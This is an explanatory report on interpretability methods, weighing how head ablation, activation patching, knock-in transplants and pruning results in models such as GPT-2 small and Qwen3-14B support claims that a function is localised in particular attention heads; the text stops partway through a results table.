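# Necessity and sufficiency as criteria for locating a function in attention heads

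## Attention heads and the ways of intervening on them

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that carry information from one word of a text to another. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's answers by what happens inside it, often report that a function, such as copying names or finding repeated words, "lives in" a particular head. Such a report is a localisation claim, a statement that a named part of a model carries out a named function on a stated range of inputs. The evidence usually comes from intervention, in which a researcher changes the head's output while the model runs and observes the effect on the answer.

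Suppose two heads, A and B, can each do the same job. Removing either head alone leaves the model's answers unchanged, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. The function was plainly somewhere in the two heads, yet it seems wrong to locate it in A, since the model answers the same way without it, and the same reasoning applies to B.

Real models come close to this. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) knocked out all the heads in GPT-2 small that they had credited with producing a certain answer. The model's score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence it has already seen once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reported that removing the five clearest examples from each of several models destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this capability.

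### What a head does

Most examples will use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Prompts of this type come from a study by Wang and colleagues, who call the task indirect object identification.

The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a row of attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes every token position separately. None of these parts hands its result straight to the next. Each adds its output to a running sum, one sum per token position, which researchers call the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream at any depth is simply the original token vector plus the outputs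 of all earlier layers. If $x$ is the stream before a row of heads $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the stream after it is

$$x + \sum_k h_k(x).$$

A head "reads" from the stream at some positions and "writes" to the stream at another; both words stand for matrix multiplications. At position $i$ the head's output is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j.$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ reads from position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ determines what information is read, and $W_O$ determines the direction in which the result is added to the residual stream at $i$. Where a head attends is therefore set separately from what it moves. On the example prompt, a few late heads, the "name movers", attend from the last position mostly to "Mary" and write a vector that favours "Mary" as the next token.

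The heads' outputs are added together, so removing a head should mean removing its term from the sum, but this is easy to implement incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program that was meant to remove a head by zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. $W_O$ has already mixed the heads together by that point, so the slice doesn't correspond to any single head. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the faulty and corrected effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

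After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position (a step called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John", and it equals the log-odds between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts for this task, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

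The difference between the two names' scores has two advantages over a count of right answers. Anything that raises both names equally, such as the cue that some name is due, cancels out of the difference. Accuracy can also miss the effect of removing a head. Huang notes that on a copying task GPT-2 small gets right 99.5% of the time, removing a head can make the model considerably less confident without changing a single answer. On an arithmetic task where the model gets every answer wrong, accuracy cannot fall any further.

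### Taking a head away

A transformer has no blank value for a head's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so ablating a head requires replacing its output with another vector. Below, $a(x)$ is the head's output on prompt $x$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the three usual substitutes, slightly simplified here:

- Zero ablation replaces $a(x)$ with a vector of zeros.
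- Mean ablation replaces $a(x)$ with $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')]$, the head's average output over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces $a(x)$ with $a(x')$, the head's output on one other prompt drawn at random.

Setting a head's output to zero is not a neutral way to remove it, because later components may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they preferred to replace the output with a mean. They averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, because every ordinary Mary-and-John prompt repeats a name, and a mean over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The head's substitute output could still carry the information that a name belongs here, but no longer which name, or that one had occurred twice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness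 Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states that mean and resample ablation both delete what varies across the reference prompts and preserve what stays the same, so what "removing the head" means depends on the reference set.

The inserted vector can also cause damage of its own. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of the head's information about the prompt, from spoofing, where the inserted vector gives later components misleading information or a combination of inputs that never arose in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant vector that does the least damage. For the median component on the Mary-and-John task, this constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, so the extra damage from the other three methods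 cannot come from losing such information. These gaps are large, but the median component probably contributes little to this task, and the proportions may well differ for the heads researchers care about. Zero ablation is still in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used it for its main experiments, conceded that zero is arbitrary, and repeated the experiments with means as a check.

### Copying activations between runs

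Ablation tends to remove many things at once. Activation patching is narrower, because the substitute comes from a prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. (The literature also calls it causal tracing or interchange intervention.) Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs, which make up the core of the procedure:

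1. Choose a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a matched corrupted prompt that does not. For the example, change the second "John" to "Mary": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, store every head's output and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". This is the clean run.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same difference. This is the corrupted run.
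4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored output from the clean run. Let everything after that head recompute.
5. Record the logit difference once more and work out what share of the gap the patch has closed.
6. Repeat for every head of interest.

The share in step 5 is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

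If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −2.1, patching the head has restored 1.4 of the difference of 7 between the clean and corrupted runs, or a fraction of 0.2. Researchers call copying from the clean run into the corrupted one denoising and copying in the other direction noising, and the two give different information.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the choice of head. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the correct name and its position in the sentence. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the name but leaves the answer in first place, so patching would detect a head that tracks only the answer's position with the first corruption but not with the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several such variants of this sentence and warn that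 a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts that produced it. Patching can also miss heads. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers when they used the first corruption and counted a head as found if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean.

### Total and direct effect

In step 4 everything after the patched head recomputes. The result is therefore the head's total effect, which includes whatever later heads and MLPs do in response. One can also hold all of them at their original values and ask what the change in this head alone does to the output. That is the direct effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both with the "do" notation of causal inference, in which $\text{do}(Z = z')$ means "set $Z$ to $z'$ by force". Let $u$ be the prompt, $Y$ the output score, $Z$ the head's output, $z$ its natural value, $z'$ the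 substitute, and $M$ all the other components, with natural values $m(u)$. Then

$$TE = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$DE = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z', M = m(u))) - Y(u).$$

The direct effect is easy to compute because the final residual stream is a sum that includes each head's output. If the rescaling in LayerNorm is held fixed, a head's direct contribution to the logit difference is the dot product of its output at the last position with the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". A head's output at the second "John" has a direct effect of zero, because it reaches the last position only through later heads, but its total effect may be large.

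The direct and total effects of an ablation can also differ the other way round. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The direct effect is −0.5 and the total effect is −0.2, because later components change their output and restore 0.3.

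McGrath and colleagues give an extreme case of this in a toy model. A component outputs $x = u$, a later one outputs $f$, and the result is $y = x + f$. In the first version, $f$ is 0 when $x$ equals $u$, and otherwise $f$ equals $u$. With $u = 2$, the intact model gives $2 + 0 = 2$. Setting $x$ to zero gives $0 + 2 = 2$, so the total effect is zero and the direct effect is −2. In the second version, $f$ always equals $-x$, so the later component cancels the earlier one's output. The result is 0 with or without the ablation, so the total effect is again zero and the direct effect −2. Both effects are the same in the two versions, even though the component supplies the whole result in the first and its output is always cancelled in the second.

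"Direct effect" has a second meaning in some papers. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) starts from a change to the input and calls its effect on the output direct if it doesn't pass through the head under study, and indirect if it does. From here on, this report uses McGrath and colleagues' definitions.

### What a localisation claim has to specify

The claim "head 9.9 moves names", where 9.9 means layer 9, head 9, counting from zero, is too vague for an experiment to refute. A testable version is that, on two-name sentences built from a given set of templates, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the non-repeated name to the last position, as measured by the fall in logit difference when the head's mean output over three-name sentences replaces its own. This version specifies a component, a function, a range of inputs, a metric and a replacement value. If a claim omits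 any of the five, two careful people can get opposite results without either having made a mistake.

The range of inputs alone can greatly change the result. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, searched Pythia-410M for the heads responsible for a shift in its preferred answer when a prompt contains 150 copies of a symbol instead of 50. Zeroing a single head removed 91% of the shift when those copies came first in the sequence, but zeroing twelve heads removed only 66% when they came after the other symbol. The replacement value can matter just as much. *Through the Looking Glass* kept one set of components intact and replaced all others. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeroing makes the set look more sufficient than it is, because it also removes components that worked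 against the prediction.

The function is the hardest of the five to determine, because an intervention yields a number and the researcher has to supply the description. Huang picked out five heads. Removing them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word in the copying task by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random heads. The effect is solid, but it is unclear whether it had anything to do with copying, because removing the same heads also hurt arithmetic, and in a larger rerun the excess damage to copying was no greater than chance would explain (p = 0.274).

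Even a fully specified claim that "the function lives in A" can mean three things. It may mean that A *can* compute the function, so that A is enough to produce the behaviour; that A *does* compute it on this input, so that the answer in the undisturbed run came from A; or that the model *cannot do without* A. In the puzzle of the two heads, the first reading is true of both heads and the third is false of both. The second is open, because the removal experiments give the same results whether A and B both write the answer every time or B does nothing until A is gone. Measuring direct effects in the intact run would help, since an idle B should show almost none, but the erasing toy model gives a reason not to rely on direct effects alone. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility belongs to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the parts that compensate after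 its removal.

Current papers still shift between interpretations of a patching result. *HydraHead* (2026) describes patching a corrupted activation into a clean run and takes a negligible change in the logit difference as a sign that the component is dispensable. It describes all other components as staying at their clean values. Taken literally, this measures the direct effect, and every later head may still depend on a head that has no direct effect. If the later components do recompute, a negligible change shows that the model can do without this one head on these prompts while all the others are in place, but the head may still have produced the answer.

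## Necessity: what removing a head shows

A removal experiment bears on the claim that the model cannot do without a head. Strictly, a head is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears once a researcher replaces the head's output. The loss is usually partial, though, so necessity is better treated as a matter of degree. Let $R$ be the set of heads already ablated, and let $m(x; R)$ be the model's score on prompt $x$ with those heads ablated. The necessity of a further head $h$ is the average additional loss from ablating it too:

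$$N(h \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,m(x; R) - m(x; R \cup \{h\})\,\big].$$

Four choices determine this number: the range of prompts $D$, the metric $m$, the replacement value, and $R$, the state of all the other heads. $R$ is easy to overlook because the usual experiment leaves it empty. The researcher ablates one head, records the score, restores the head and moves on to the next. This tests whether each head is necessary while all the others are in place.

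If the logit difference is 3.5 when at least one of the two heads A and B works and 0 when neither does, then $N(A \mid \varnothing) = 0$ and $N(A \mid \{B\}) = 3.5$. Neither value is more correct than the other as "the" necessity of A. In GPT-2 small, there are 143 heads besides A, so $R$ can be any of $2^{143}$ sets, and a sweep over single heads tests only $R = \varnothing$. The heads left in place recompute their outputs after the ablation, so $N$ measures a total effect.

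The choice of metric can even determine whether removing heads appears to help or hurt. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied Qwen3-8B, a model whose step-by-step "thinking" mode users can switch off. With the mode off, the researchers zeroed a handful of heads that were active only in that setting. The score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 30.0% to 36.6% when the model had one attempt per problem. When they allowed up to 64 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the intact model scored slightly higher.

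Noising is the most targeted version of the test. It copies a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as a test of whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The heads it finds depend on the pair of prompts. If the clean prompt is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the corrupted prompt is "Joe Biden is the leader of", noising will find heads that process which politician is named. A head that contributes only the information that the answer is a country has the same output on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

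### The pruning studies of 2019

The belief that most attention heads are dispensable comes largely from two studies of pruning, the removal of parts from a trained network. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in two trained models without retraining them. One model translated English into French and had 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. The other was BERT, which has 144 heads and was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

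"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reports removing a translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed BLEU significantly, and four of those raised the score. The largest loss from any single head was 0.53 points. At the threshold of p < 0.01, about one of the 96 removals would appear significant by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real. The paper concludes that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". This qualification matters because each head was removed with all the others in place, so the result doesn't show that many heads could be removed together.

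They next removed every head in a layer except the best one. This did not significantly reduce BERT's performance at any layer. The translation model also worked adequately with a single head in most layers, but its score fell by 13.56 points when the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which brings information about the source sentence into the translation, was reduced to one head. The effects of removing heads individually poorly predict the effect of removing them together. In the encoder's first layer, the individual effects of any fifteen heads add up to a loss of at most 0.51 points, but removing fifteen together lowered the score by at least 1.31.

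Finally, they pruned heads across the whole model, starting with those the output was least sensitive to. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. On some other classification tasks, they could remove 50% or 60% of BERT's heads. These fractions are large, but much smaller than the single-head results would suggest.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) first assigned roles to the 48 encoder heads of their translation models. They called a head positional if at least 90% of the time it attended most strongly to a token at one fixed offset, such as the previous word. They called a head syntactic if it picked out a grammatical relation, such as verb to subject, at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the typical distance between the two words. One head in the first layer attended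 to the rarest words in the sentence.

They then multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates, which pushed the model to shut off the heads whose removal hurt performance least. On one English–Russian dataset, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the original with 10 of its 48 encoder heads. On film subtitles, it stayed within 0.25 BLEU with four. The model shut off the heads with identifiable roles last.

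Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder as they pruned its heads, but fixed the decoder's weights so that the decoder could not take over the pruned heads' functions. As the number of heads fell, some functions "drifted", with positional heads beginning to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows that further training can turn a 48-head encoder into a 10-head one, but not that the original encoder relied on only ten heads.

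When Michel and colleagues cut their encoder's self-attention to 20% of its heads without retraining, BLEU fell by about 6 points, to around 30. Voita and colleagues cut theirs to 21% with retraining and lost 0.15 points. Retraining probably accounts for a good part of the gap, although the models, the target languages and the methods of choosing heads also differ.

Researchers still cite both studies as evidence of massive redundancy. Kadem and Zheng (2026) do so in their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, but they overstate the share of BERT's heads that Michel and colleagues could remove. They also caution that when two components do the same job, importance belongs to the combination, so no score for a single head will capture it. Huang makes a related point about the pruning results, which is that a head may do something specific to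 a task and still be prunable.

### Damage from the replacement itself

A fall in the score can also mislead, because the replacement value may break a later computation that never used the head's information. A toy example shows how. Suppose head $h$ outputs 5 on every prompt, another head outputs the relevant information $s = 3$, and a later block computes

$$\max(0,\; h + s - 5).$$

The intact model's answer is 3. Zeroing $h$ changes the answer to $\max(0, -2) = 0$, even though $h$ carried no information about the prompt. Mean ablation replaces $h$'s output with its mean, 5, and leaves the answer at 3.

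Replacing $h$ with its mean can also mislead. Suppose $h$ is $+5$ on half the prompts and $-5$ on the other half, depending on something irrelevant to the task, and the block uses $|h|$ in place of $h$. The mean is then 0, a value the head never produces, and inserting it again destroys the answer. Resampling inserts $+5$ or $-5$, which leaves $|h|$ at 5 and the answer unchanged.

Resampling also fails if a third head $g$ always has the same value as $h$ and the block computes $\max(0,\; s - |h - g|)$. A value of $h$ taken from another prompt differs from $g$ half the time, and then the answer drops to 0. Li and Janson call this spoofing, as opposed to deleting information.

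Their remedy starts from a question: what is the best the model could have done without this component? Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction, $M_h(x, a)$ its prediction with the head's output set to the constant $a$, and $L$ a measure of the distance between two predictions. Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(M_h(x, a),\, M(x))\big],$$

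which they find by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. A short argument shows why this constant is special. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from an unrelated prompt all insert a value chosen without regard to the current prompt. Each therefore amounts to inserting a constant, or to drawing one at random. The average damage over random draws can't be lower than the damage done by the best constant, so optimal ablation sets a floor under all these methods. If even the best constant does serious damage, no replacement of this kind would have spared the model.

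Optimal ablation also has limits. In the last toy case, no constant agrees with $g$ on every prompt, so some spoofing remains, as Li and Janson concede it may. The constant is fitted to the prompts in $D$, so it can supply anything those prompts have in common. If the right answer were always "Mary", the best constant could favour "Mary", and a head that normally worked out the name would look unnecessary. Li and Janson measure damage as distance from the intact model's predictions, so an ablation that improved the answers would count as harmful.

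The choice of ablation method affects how components rank in a real model. On the Mary-and-John task, Li and Janson ranked GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs by the damage each method caused. They compared each ranking with one from a form of noising that changes only the names in the prompt. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

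Noising is imperfect because the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one, so the patched value still carries some information about the clean prompt. Zeroing is still clearly the outlier, and a result that appears only under zeroing deserves suspicion. Noising is probably the best first choice when the prompt format permits matched pairs, and mean or optimal ablation when it doesn't.

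### Comparing a head with other heads

Even with a sensible replacement, a loss in performance means little without knowing the effect of removing other heads. Park and colleagues made this comparison in two distilled reasoning models, which are smaller models trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. For each task, they identified a circuit, a connected subset of components that they credited with the behaviour. "Reasoning heads" were those in the distilled model's circuit but not in the circuit of the original model, before distillation. They zeroed 5 to 10 of these heads at a time, and did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME'24 and on AMC, an easier mathematics competition.

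| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME'24 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME'24 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Original model's heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues' claim that ablating the reasoning heads "consistently degrades performance" holds only for the smaller model, whose scores fell on all four benchmarks. In the larger model, three of the four scores rose. The drop on AIME'24 from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem, because the benchmark has only 30.

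The results for the comparison groups are more worrying. In the smaller model, removing heads from the original model's circuit hurt AMC more than removing the reasoning heads did, and removing the trivia heads reduced every score to zero. The trivia heads may do something that all text generation requires, or zeroing them may have produced values that later layers never received in training. A zero ablation alone can't distinguish these explanations, and neither supports the view that the reasoning heads have a special role in reasoning.

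Huang built more careful controls around the earlier copying task, in which GPT-2 small sees four words and then has to complete a repetition of them. After correcting the code that had zeroed a mixture of heads, Huang added automatic tests to confirm that the intervention changed only the chosen head's slice. The metric was the log-probability of the right word, because accuracy was near its ceiling on copying and at its floor on arithmetic.

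The experiment used half of the 200 copying prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to measure those effects. Without this split, some heads would be selected by luck and their effects would look too large. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. Matching by layer matters because four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, where an ablation can disturb every later layer. Even the layer-matched sets lowered the log-probability by only 0.051 on average, compared with 0.412 for the selected heads, and no random set of either kind lowered it as much as the selected five. This is good evidence that the model depends on these heads when it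 copies.

To test whether the model depends on these heads for copying in particular, Huang subtracted the damage that removing them did to arithmetic prompts. The remainder was 0.139, which implies a loss of about 0.27 on arithmetic, so roughly two thirds of the damage was not specific to copying. Removing random heads left a remainder at least that large often enough to give p = 0.078. In the larger rerun, which used 500 prompts per task, the remainder fell to 0.056. Huang had committed to reporting that rerun whatever the outcome.

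The same procedure did find a specific effect in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, where the remainder was 0.492, compared with 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001). The method can therefore detect specificity, so its failure to find any in GPT-2 small is some evidence against it there. But arithmetic is an odd control, because GPT-2 small answered none of the sums correctly. The heads' effect on arithmetic can hardly be damage to a working ability, and may reflect a more general disturbance. Huang tried only this one control task and didn't repeat the experiment with mean ablation. It would be worth trying other control tasks and mean ablation before ruling out these heads.

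### When removal changes nothing

A null result has at least three explanations besides a faulty experiment: the head may be irrelevant, another head may take over its function, or a later component may respond in a way that masks the loss. Researchers call either kind of compensation self-repair. The invented numbers below show how these cases can look alike when we measure only the model's output. Each entry is a head's contribution to the logit difference before and after head A is removed.

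| Case | A | B | C | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is irrelevant | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| B takes over from A | 4 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| C had been cancelling A | 2 → 0 | 4 → 4 | −2 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| A and B both contribute throughout | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 2 |

The ablation score $N(A \mid \varnothing)$ is zero in the first three rows, so it does not distinguish them, even though A produces the entire answer in the second row when the model is intact. Measuring A's direct effect in the intact model would separate the first row from the other two. Ablating B alone would separate the second from the third, because the logit difference stays at 4 in the second, where A supplies all of it, and falls to 0 in the third, where C cancels what A adds.

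The bottom row differs from the others, though people often group them together. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so when two heads both push towards "Mary", removing either one normally lowers the logit difference. Accuracy doesn't change, because a difference of 2 still gives the right name. A is therefore dispensable if the behaviour in question is the right answer, but not if it is the model's confidence in that answer. When several heads can each produce the behaviour, as in the "OR" arrangement that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, researchers need to consider the metric as carefully as the heads.

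Averaging over prompts can also hide a head's importance. Removing a head that matters a great deal on one prompt in fifty will barely change the mean, and a head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others may have a mean effect of zero. When Michel and colleagues estimated importance from gradients, they found it crucial to take the absolute value for each example before averaging, because large positive and negative contributions otherwise cancelled out. The spread across prompts is easy to report and worth reporting alongside the mean.

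### What one may conclude

We can conclude that the model's performance depends on a head's output, on the prompts tested and with all other heads in place, if ablating the head meets four conditions. The score drops, the code removes what it should, the drop is larger than for matched heads on fresh prompts, and the result holds with a different replacement value.

Saying that the head performs the function is a stronger claim. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron produces "Prize" from the two words. Noising either component breaks the behaviour, yet the head only moves a word and has no part in choosing "Prize". Huang ranks the possible claims from correlation and decodability (whether one can read the information off the head's output), to an intervention effect,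 then a specific causal contribution, and finally a mechanistic role. The evidence for the five heads in GPT-2 small shows an intervention effect. A successful contrast with other tasks would support a specific causal contribution, but explaining what the heads compute would require different experiments.

A null result, in which removing a head causes no measurable change in the metric, shows only that the model can do without that head on these prompts while the other heads remain. It does not show what the head did in the intact run. Finding fifty heads that the model can do without one at a time also reveals very little about what will happen when all fifty are removed at once.

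## Sufficiency: restoring a head, transplanting it and running it alone

Researchers can also test whether a head is sufficient for a function, rather than whether the model can do without it. Strictly speaking, no head is sufficient on its own, because it needs a text to read and an unembedding matrix to turn its output into words, so every sufficiency test supplies something besides the head. Three tests go by that name, and they differ mainly in how much they supply.

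| Test | What the researcher supplies | What the rest of the model does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | One head's output from the clean run | Runs on a matched corrupted prompt | This output carries enough of the difference between the two prompts to bring the answer back |
| Knock-in | The outputs of a set of heads from one text | Runs on another text that favours a different answer | These outputs can override the new text |
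| Circuit-only run | The clean prompt | Outputs replacement values everywhere outside the chosen set | The set can work out the answer from the prompt, given whatever the replacement values contain |

### Restoring a head in a corrupted run

Denoising uses two prompts that share nearly all their words, so the corrupted run already contains the information common to both, such as that the next word should be a name, and the head doesn't have to supply it.

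A restored head's output also reflects all the clean computation that came before it, which is easier to miss. In GPT-2 small, for example, earlier heads determine which name the name mover 9.9 attends to. Zhang and Nanda describe one of them, head 0.10, as attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling that the name has occurred twice. When a researcher copies 9.9's clean output into the corrupted run, the result of 0.10's clean computation comes with it, even though 0.10 itself is still processing the corrupted prompt. The score would not show that 0.10 had contributed.

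Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that every route from the changed words to the answer passes through. Once these components have their clean outputs, everything before them can stay corrupted. In the extreme case, copying the residual stream at the last position after the last layer restores the answer perfectly in any model on any task, because only the final rescaling and the unembedding come after it. A perfect score there is no evidence of where the model computed the answer. Denoising is more informative when the restored part is small and early enough that little of the computation comes before it.

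The score can also rise because a patch breaks the model. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. A patch that broke the model so that "Mary" and "John" got equal logits would bring the difference to 0 and count as a recovery of one half. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's score separately. A patch that lowers "John" without raising "Mary" is weak evidence that the head carries the right name.

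### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, mentioned earlier, illustrates the cross-section point. Its head, L0H0, copies the embedding of "Nobel" (the vector representing the word) to the position of "Peace". Its neuron, L1N42, raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present there. Nothing else in the model matters. The corrupted prompt is two random English words, X and Y.

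1. Restore the neuron's clean output. "Prize" returns, because the neuron computed that output in the clean run, where both words were present.
2. Restore the head's clean output instead. The second position now holds a copy of "Nobel" together with the embedding of Y. The neuron needs "Peace" as well, so "Prize" does not return.
3. Restore only the embedding of "Peace". The head is still copying X, so this fails too.
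4. Restore the head's output and the embedding of "Peace" together. The neuron has both words and "Prize" returns.

The neuron is one cross-section of this circuit, and the head together with the "Peace" embedding is another. A denoising sweep, which restores one component at a time, finds only the neuron. Noising finds all four parts (the two embeddings, the head and the neuron), since corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Someone who relied on the denoising sweep alone to identify the circuit would miss the head and could not explain how "Nobel" reached the neuron.

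The result also depends on the corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two narrower corruptions, each of which replaces only one of the words. The outcomes below follow from how they define the circuit.

| Component restored | Corrupted prompt "X Y" | Corrupted prompt "X Peace" | Corrupted prompt "Nobel Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | fails | restores "Prize" | fails |
| Embedding of "Peace" | fails | fails | restores "Prize" |
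| Head L0H0 | fails | restores "Prize" | fails |
| Neuron L1N42 | restores "Prize" | restores "Prize" | restores "Prize" |

Head L0H0 is sufficient against "X Peace" because the corrupted prompt supplies the other half of the input the neuron needs. It is not sufficient against "Nobel Y" because it already copies "Nobel" there, so restoring its output changes nothing. Whether the head counts as sufficient therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the head.

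Path patching changes what one component passes to one other component, so it can test each connection separately. It is enough to restore a cross-section of the circuit, made up of the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. The head then recomputes its output with the right word and passes it to the neuron. If the researcher instead starts from the clean run and corrupts everything that can be spared, all three connections in the circuit have to stay clean, because the one from the head to the neuron now needs protecting as well.

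### Transplanting heads into another patient's notes

Denoising between near-identical prompts is a rather weak test of whether a head is sufficient, since the corrupted run differs from the clean one in only one respect. A knock-in is a stronger test because it inserts the head's outputs into the run on a text that differs in most respects and contains evidence for another answer.

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, ran both a removal test and a knock-in on decisions about hospital patients. The model, Qwen3-14B, has 1,600 attention heads. Saha Roy gave it a discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, and let it reason in writing about which codes applied. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time. Its choice of "N", which stands for a broad clinical area or "chapter", is therefore the choice of a single token. The corpus held 100 of these written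 answers, covering 94 summaries. Saha Roy scored each choice by its margin,

$$\text{margin} = \text{logit}(\text{chosen token}) - \log \sum_{c} e^{\text{logit}(c)},$$

where $c$ runs over the competing tokens. The margin is the log-odds of the chosen token against all its competitors, in units called nats.

To rank the heads, Saha Roy estimated how much removing each head reduced the margin, then subtracted the head's effect at places in the text where the model had no decision to make. Without this subtraction, the procedure identified 309 heads as significantly positive even at those places.

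The knock-in starts from the point where the model chose a chapter letter for one patient. Saha Roy found a point in another patient's text where the model chose a different letter, inserted the first patient's token at that position along with the outputs of the chosen heads, and read off the margin of the first patient's letter. Recovery is

$$\frac{\text{margin}_{\text{set}} - \text{margin}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{margin}_{\text{all}} - \text{margin}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

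where "all" means that all 1,600 heads have their outputs from the first patient. That full transplant reproduced the original margin to within the hardware's noise, which is a useful check that the code inserts what it should. The table gives medians over the corpus for the chapter letter. "Top" heads are those with the highest rank and "bottom" heads those with the lowest.

| Number of heads | Margin destroyed by removal: top | Random | Bottom | Recovery after knock-in: top | Random | Bottom |
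|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

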